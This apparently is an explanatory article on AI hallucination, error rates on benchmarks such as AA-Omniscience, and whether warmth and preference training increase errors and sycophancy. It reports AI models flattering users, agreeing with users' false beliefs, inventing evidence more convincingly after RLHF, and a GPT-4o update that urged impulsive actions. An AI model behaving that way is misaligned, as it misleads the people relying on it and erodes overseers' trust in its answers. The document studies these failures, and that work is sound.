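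Naboulsi suspected that models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well supported. If so, invented citations should have increased most where they would help an answer most, but they didn't. The increase could also come from models getting better at following instructions, since a pretrained model that ignores a request for sources will rarely invent any. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

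The theorem also applies only to calibrated, pretrained models, whereas a finished assistant has been trained further and may not be calibrated. Charts reproduced in OpenAI's preprint show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but not afterwards. So the 20% result is not an estimate of how often an assistant gets birthdays wrong. Further training can push the rate below 20% by teaching the model to abstain, but it could also add errors, for instance if human raters prefer assertive answers.

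### Are the errors inevitable?

OpenAI's preprint describes a simple system that never states a falsehood. It answers questions using a database of correct answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would make a poor assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid false answers if it is allowed to abstain, though some questions will inevitably go unanswered.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model has to make things up, only that it cannot know everything.

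*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies directly to OpenAI, arguing that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer and that incentives affect only how it appears on the surface. The same group's earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), takes the same view, and the later paper cites it as evidence that only an addition to the architecture can eliminate hallucination.

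The evidence does not support blaming these errors entirely on the transformer. Miao and Kearns found the same link between one-off facts and errors in word-pair models, which are not transformers. Wei and colleagues kept the architecture the same, changed only the reward, and got an error rate of 16% instead of 57%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining error rate is still substantial.

Models can also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may pick Einstein, despite the word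 "not", because his name and relativity appear together so often in its training text. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

The same thing happens with everyday questions. Hu and colleagues report that many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. On 500 questions of this type, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Seeing that the car has to be at the car wash doesn't require a rare fact. In these cases, the common association between short distances and walking overrides the details of the question.

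### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if something inside it differs between correct answers and fabricated ones. Researchers look for this difference in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a small separate program, called a probe or classifier, to predict from those numbers whether an answer will be right.

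*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) found such signals by comparing probes that read a model's own hidden states with probes that read another model's. If both did equally well, the signal might only reflect how hard the question was. On factual questions, the probes that read the model's own states did better, which suggests that those states contain some information about what that particular model has stored. The paper reports no such advantage in mathematical reasoning.

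A signal inside the model does not necessarily affect what it writes. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted information partway through a task, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect this and seemed to depend on whether the final answer looked plausible. Asking such a model how sure it is may therefore tell a user little about whether the steps behind the answer were sound.

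Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested questions about invented subjects, so the only good response was to refuse. Models made up answers more often when the relation between subject and answer was "linear", meaning that roughly the same simple calculation turns the model's internal representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The proposed explanation is that the calculation produces an answer even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

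Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) identified a more serious limit of the internal signals in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They asked two small open models 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers into two types. Some were guesses about unfamiliar subjects, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model knew nothing about. Others came from a strong but misleading association. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there rather than in Honolulu. To tell the types apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

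Existing detection methods worked well on the guesses about unfamiliar subjects, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93 for the Llama model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the misleading associations, they scored between 0.48 and 0.69. Inside the model, recalling a false association looks much like recalling a fact. The hidden states seem to show whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

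The second type is more common for the subjects people are likely to ask about. A misleading association led to about 3 in 10 wrong answers about the best-known subjects, but only about 1 in 100 about the least-known. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong and still answer those it got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions about unfamiliar subjects, but only 33% of those where a strong association misled it.

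## How often are current assistants wrong, and do they admit not knowing?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a "hallucination rate" of 59% on a test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate covers only the questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how often Astra is wrong overall. Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer to the rest. The same article ranks it second among all models for how many facts it gets right.

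### Four percentages from one test

Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. That rate applies only to the other 40% of questions, so about 24% of all its responses are wrong (59% of 40%). Leaving partial answers aside, the remaining 16% are abstentions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 60% |
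| Error share | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | about 24% |
| Abstention share | Abstentions ÷ all questions | about 16% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 59% |

The error share estimates how often someone will get a wrong answer if they ask questions like those in the test. The hallucination rate describes what the model tends to do when it lacks the right answer. Someone who already has an answer knows that the model didn't abstain, so a more useful figure for them than either is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The model in the example gave about 84 answers for every 100 questions, and 24 of those answers, or nearly three in ten, were wrong.

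The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the example learns the answers to eight of the 16 questions it had abstained on, and nothing else changes. It still gives 24 wrong answers, but out of 32 questions not answered correctly instead of 40, so its rate rises from about 60% to 75%. The rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

Sources define "hallucination rate" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the error share in the table. OpenAI's launch post for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed this to 2% within hours, and had changed the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A rate of 2% on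 one test and 59% on another conflict only if both tests use the same questions and the same denominator.

### The latest results

The 59% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test built by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

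The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, nearly the same as Astra's.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
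|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | below 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | about 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | at most 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | at most 68% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | at most 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most 66% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from an October 2026 article by Artificial Analysis. Only Fable's accuracy has been published. Astra's must be lower because Astra ranks behind Fable. The other limits follow from the net scores. Three settings of Fable hold the top three places, with 67, 65 and 64, so no other model can score above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a model would need an accuracy of about 66% to reach that score, so Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy can't be much higher.

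These limits are enough to show how differently the leading models behave when they lack an answer. Fable left about 9% of the questions without a full answer. Gemini 4 Argon must have left at least a third without one, but no more than 4% of its responses were wrong. Some current assistants admit ignorance nearly every time they lack an answer, but the two that have the most factual knowledge guess more than half the time.

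A model can have a low rate without knowing much, though, because it can decline to answer. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3. A model that small can't have stored many of these facts.

Newer models in the same family do not always guess less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the older set of questions, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that Fable 5.1 answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly, compared with 22.0% for Fable 5. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. Fable 5.1 attempted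 93.4% of the questions.

Accuracy and hallucination rate can improve together. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by eight percentage points between those two OpenAI models, while the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

Models have made a lot of progress on the error share. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for every wrong one. Artificial Analysis now also counts abstention in its main ranking of models, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses.

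Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained their models on them. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

### When a wrong answer costs points

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models guess less when told the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026, they put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question is in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages below are out of date, but the same method can be used to test their successors.

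They began with the plain questions and a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, independently, and gave the first answer if it judged that the two agreed. Otherwise, it abstained.

The paper reports each model's accuracy and a score in which each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of questions answered wrongly. GPT-5, for example, got 49% of the questions right and scored 5%, so it got about 44% wrong. The table gives this share for each model, to within about a percentage point.

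| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but also some of its right ones, roughly one for every four wrong answers removed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

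The table also shows how the choice of denominator affects a ranking. Before the check, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest share of wrong answers. But it almost never abstained, so under Artificial Analysis' definition its hallucination rate would be about 97%, the worst of the four. Claude Opus 4.5 would have the best rate, at about 48%, even though it gave slightly more wrong answers than Gemini.

A consistency check can catch only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model doesn't know a person's birthday, it will probably name two different dates and then abstain. If a strong association in the training text leads it to the same wrong answer both times, the check misses the error. This probably explains some of the 14% of GPT-5's answers that were still wrong. The check also takes more computing, since the model has to answer twice and compare the results.

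The researchers then stated the scoring in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". Answering pays only above the threshold L/(1 + L), because that is where the average score for an answer reaches zero, the same as for abstaining. With p as the chance of being right and L as the penalty, that average is

p − L(1 − p).

At a penalty of three points, for example, a model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering.

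In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated stakes rose. Without any consistency check, telling the models about a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

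The same calculation works for Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience, although the questions are different. With 79% right and 12% wrong, it would score 43 out of 100 at a penalty of three points and −29 at a penalty of nine. A model with Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate would stay above zero even at nine points, provided it answered more than about 26% of the questions correctly. The newer models can therefore stay above zero at heavier penalties than the four in the experiment, but Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable of them, still gives too many wrong answers for a task where one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

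Another result suggests that a model can abstain mostly on questions it would probably get wrong. Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, which abstained on 63.2% of them. When they told it that there was no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right.

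### Why hard tests overstate everyday errors

Test-makers choose hard questions because easy ones don't separate good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis removed questions from its test when too many models could answer them. The error rate on such a test therefore applies only to difficult questions, and people also ask assistants many easier ones.

An assistant's everyday error rate can be well below its test result. Suppose someone asks 100 factual questions. Ninety are easy, such as capitals and cooking times, and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong. The other ten are as hard as the questions in AA-Omniscience, and it gets 12% of them wrong. On average, it will give about two wrong answers. All these figures except the 12% are invented. Many requests also don't ask for a fact. Only about a quarter of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied were for looking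 up information.

Both tests also mainly measure what a model can recall, but many assistants can now search the web before they answer. An assistant that does search is less likely to make a confident error about an obscure date.

Everyday use can also be harder than a test because a typical reply contains many statements, while a test question has one short answer. If each of 20 statements independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 18%. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how often assistants are wrong. Real questions may also leave out details that the answer depends on, such as the country the person lives in.

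The average also obscures differences between users. Someone who uses an assistant mostly for rare diseases or points of tax law will ask the hard questions far more often than someone who uses it for recipes.

### Audits of practical questions

Some organisations have tested assistants on questions closer to what people really ask. These organisations often report headline figures much higher than the error shares above, mainly because they count more kinds of fault.

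*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the results of "Artificial Authority", a study published in September 2026 by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked every model 121 questions, five times each, about subjects such as mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The 17 current models failed 57% of the time.

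To pass, an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Of the answers that failed, 55.5% were incomplete, for example because they left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers) and outdated guidance for 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers).

These categories cover only about 64% of the failures. If each failed answer belongs to one category, and if the incomplete answers contained nothing false, then between 5% and 25% of all answers stated something untrue. Even the upper end of that range is well below 57%. An incomplete answer can still do harm, for example when someone misses a tax deadline because the assistant didn't mention it.

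The results varied a lot with the question and the model:

- On the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, the average pass rate was 54%. On the hard ones, which combined several tax rules, it was 12%.
- Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.
- The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall but failed 67% of the hard questions.

Saturn also found that wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. The company has a commercial interest in showing that consumers need advisers, and it wrote the standard that the models failed. More than half of the failures were omissions, which suggests that the standard was demanding. But some questions had exact answers in published rules, so the poor results on hard questions are difficult to dismiss.

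*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an audit by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, was less discouraging. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and checked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

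The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. A test of recall would miss many of their errors. Models presented old information as current, or didn't recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the answer could be wrong for where the user lives, and the user may not know that the rules differ.

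Asking the same question every day also showed that a model can be wrong one day and right the next, which a single test can't detect. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether that day's answer is right.

Assistants did worse on rumours in a separate analysis in August 2026, when Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims, so a correct article on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer from an assistant.

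The largest of these audits was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. An issue could be inaccuracy, poor sourcing, missing context or a failure to separate fact from opinion. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

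The 20% figure is the better one to compare with an error share, although a long answer with one major mistake still counts as a failure. The journalists collected the answers in mid-2025, and the models behind all four products have changed since. The study is still useful as a record of how news answers can go wrong, but not as a current error rate.

### How search changes the errors

A model without search has to answer from what it learned in training, so when it is confidently wrong, it has typically invented or misremembered a fact. Search can supply the missing fact. When three assistants invented meanings for "PGGB" in November 2025, they either had no access to web search or didn't use it. A search would probably have found one real meaning, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

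An assistant that searches can still find an outdated page or a rule for the wrong country, misread a good source, or cite one that doesn't support its claim. The news audit found serious sourcing problems more often than major accuracy problems, and Full Fact found old policies presented as current ones. A link gives the reader somewhere to start checking, but it doesn't show that the assistant chose the right page.

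Even with a perfect search engine, an assistant would sometimes have to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer anyone could look up, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

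## Does training an assistant to please users make it less accurate?

Developers increasingly train assistants to sound friendly as well as to answer well. Training for friendliness could also cause some of the false statements that assistants make. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this by making existing models friendlier and comparing their mistakes before and after.

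### Five models with a warmer manner

The researchers started with 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained five models to imitate the warm answers: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The original and warm versions answered four sets of questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and question sets, the researchers put the average increase at 7.4 points.

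The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how the original and warm versions of a model responded when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and added that declassified US documents supported the idea of an escape.

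Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same questions with a remark added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Some remarks widened the gap between the warm and original models.

| What the user added | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
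| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The models trained to be warmer were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's mistaken view, which researchers call sycophancy.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points, but not which results the range covers. The average for plain questions is below 10 and none of the averages in the table is near 30, so the range presumably describes particular combinations of model, question set and added remark. The models did differ. In a chart of three of them, the scale runs to a loss of 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. For someone who simply asks a question, 7.4 points is the better summary of the increase.

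### Is warmth really the cause?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers were more often wrong, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

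The researchers then retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and condition. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, which suggests that neither the conversations nor the retraining process caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing the original models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently. The largest increase was 14 points, for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief.

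In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment needed another comparison. They retrained three small models on similar conversations without changing the tone of the answers. This neutral retraining did about as much harm as warm retraining. For example, a small DeepSeek-R1 model's score on trivia fell from 49% to 35% after neutral retraining and to 44% after warm retraining. Each model was tested on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and in these nine comparisons the warm version did worse than the neutral one in four, better in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the short questions in the tests.

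Both findings could be right. Shi and colleagues' models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the only model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment was also that small. The cold-style check used much larger models, and retraining did them little or no harm. Perhaps any retraining of this kind harms small models, but harms larger ones mainly when the new style is warm. Retraining the larger models in a neutral style would test this.

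Warmth also did less harm when the training examples resembled the test questions. In a second experiment of this kind, Shi and colleagues' warm Llama model scored the same as the original on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine. But all three warm models did worse on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states. Models trained to be warm only in emotional conversations did better on that test than models that were warm all the time. Results on this test are mixed, because in the first experiment the warm models did better than the neutral ones.

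None of this shows that fluency causes errors. Ibrahim and colleagues changed how friendly the answers were, but the original, warm and cold models all wrote natural prose, and the cold ones were about as accurate as the originals or better. A developer could make an assistant less effusive without making it harder to talk to.

The experiment also can't show how large the effect is in today's assistants. The models are old (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024), and the researchers retrained them only to imitate rewritten answers. Companies combine several training methods and can also reward accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that real users may rarely share their feelings while asking a factual question.

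### When raters judge the manner

Preference training can reward an answer's style over its accuracy because the reward comes from people's judgements, and people can judge how an answer sounds more easily than whether it is right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

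Assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall mark much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on these marks will tend to overvalue confident errors and undervalue cautious correct answers. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that this affects finished models. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a lot of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar marks.

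A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show the whole process. A model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In one version of the experiment, preference training raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. Evaluators accepted wrong answers 70% of the time, up from 47% before training. The trained model still invented evidence, but it did so more convincingly, and its arguments were more consistent.

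Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. It cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it didn't show the reward model the story. Under those conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

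The critics fixed one of the three set-ups by giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Preference training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, according to their ICLR blog post. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the remaining wrong answers might still have become more persuasive. They agree that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people. But their result removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary preference training makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

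Preference training seems to improve accuracy when whoever gives the reward can check the answer. After this training, for example, InstructGPT made up less on tasks such as summarising, where raters could compare the answer with the text. An obscure date is much harder for a rater to check, so a confident guess is more likely to earn a good mark.

### When the user is mistaken

A rater may also prefer an answer that agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines when this preference makes a model more sycophantic. The study used questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30%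 to 40% of the questions.

In an idealised form of preference training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. If all agreeing answers score r_A and all corrections score r_C, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β(r_A − r_C)).

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time before training, and β is 1. If answers that agree with the user score one point higher than corrections, training raises the rate to 40%. If they score one point lower, the rate falls to 8%. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, training will not make it start doing so.

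Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make an assistant more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a substantial minority.

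Some researchers suspect that the bias toward pleasing users is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person may already believe the falsehood in the answer. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to improve the model's default personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

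OpenAI's updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Its test results had looked good and early users had liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its launch process had not included a test for sycophancy, and the company promised to add one.

How easily a model accepts a user's false claims also depends on the subject. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models during long conversations. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm falsehoods that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement. DeepSeek-R1 appeared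 the easiest to persuade, but mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Four models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. These are all old models, so the ranking is little help in choosing an assistant now.

Current models still give in when users keep pressing them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *FIGS*, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model played a user who pressed for a particular response over five messages. For example, the user might be a team leader who insists, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for help writing a complaint. The share of scenarios in which an assistant gave a sycophantic response ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with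 a single question would have missed them.

These percentages are not everyday error rates. Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept the ones that another model had failed. They also counted excessive praise and unjustified advice, which can occur without a false statement.

They then tried different standing instructions. One set told the assistant to put accuracy first, and another called for the same firmness about facts but with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The table gives the results for two models. In a "cold" failure, the assistant ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings or overrode their choices.

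| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64% | 5.5% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7% | 42% | 3% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with proportionate warmth | 25% | under 2% | 8% | under 2% |

Instructions that put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy, but they often made the assistants dismissive. The balanced instructions avoided that and still cut sycophancy by more than half for both models. They may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers had adjusted them to suit the test's scoring rules. Even so, an assistant can become more truthful without becoming unkind. The accuracy instructions also didn't make the models stubborn, as none of the eight ever failed the test's rule about changing position in response to good evidence.

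### Changing what training rewards

Such instructions work around a tendency the model learned in training. Developers can also change the training reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false claim. In the simple case above, the smallest penalty that works is r_A − r_C, the amount by which agreeing answers outscore corrections. With that penalty, the model agrees with mistaken users exactly as often as it did before preference training. They derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. Using it would also require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief.

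Rewarding a model for expressing doubt is harder when the reward depends on human impressions. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers saw more errors in cautious answers, even though those answers had fewer. Checking answers against known facts avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues did this and scored "I don't know" between a right answer and a wrong one, which sharply reduced their model's errors. That reward teaches a model when to abstain, but not how confident to sound when it answers.

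A reward can cover that too if the model states its confidence as a number. Weather forecasters have long used a suitable penalty, the Brier score:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. Its average penalty is 0.30 if it always claims to be 100% sure, 0.25 if it always says 50%, and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it always says 70%. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right. Developers would also have to reward correct answers, because a model could otherwise avoid the penalty entirely by giving answers it knows are wrong and rating its confidence in them at 0%.

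## Do people believe wrong answers because they are well put?

A confident error usually does harm only if someone accepts it. A common explanation is that people accept wrong answers because the answers sound good. This makes two separate claims, that people often follow an assistant's wrong answers and that they do so because of the wording. The first could be true without the second, since a person who doesn't know the answer and has usually found the assistant reliable might accept what it says however it is worded.

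The evidence for the first claim is strong. Fewer experiments test the second, because that requires changing how an answer is expressed without changing its content.

### Trick questions with planted errors

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The Stanford Graduate School of Business illustrates it with a puzzle about lilies that double in number every day and cover a whole lake after ten days. The puzzle is to work out when they covered half the lake. The tempting answer is five days, but the right answer is nine, because the lilies double on the last day.

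*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions of this kind to study "cognitive surrender", its term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In the first experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation either way.

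Participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates the model's influence, because some participants who followed the wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. The planted error was an answer that many people reach by themselves, and participants without the assistant got 54% of the questions wrong.

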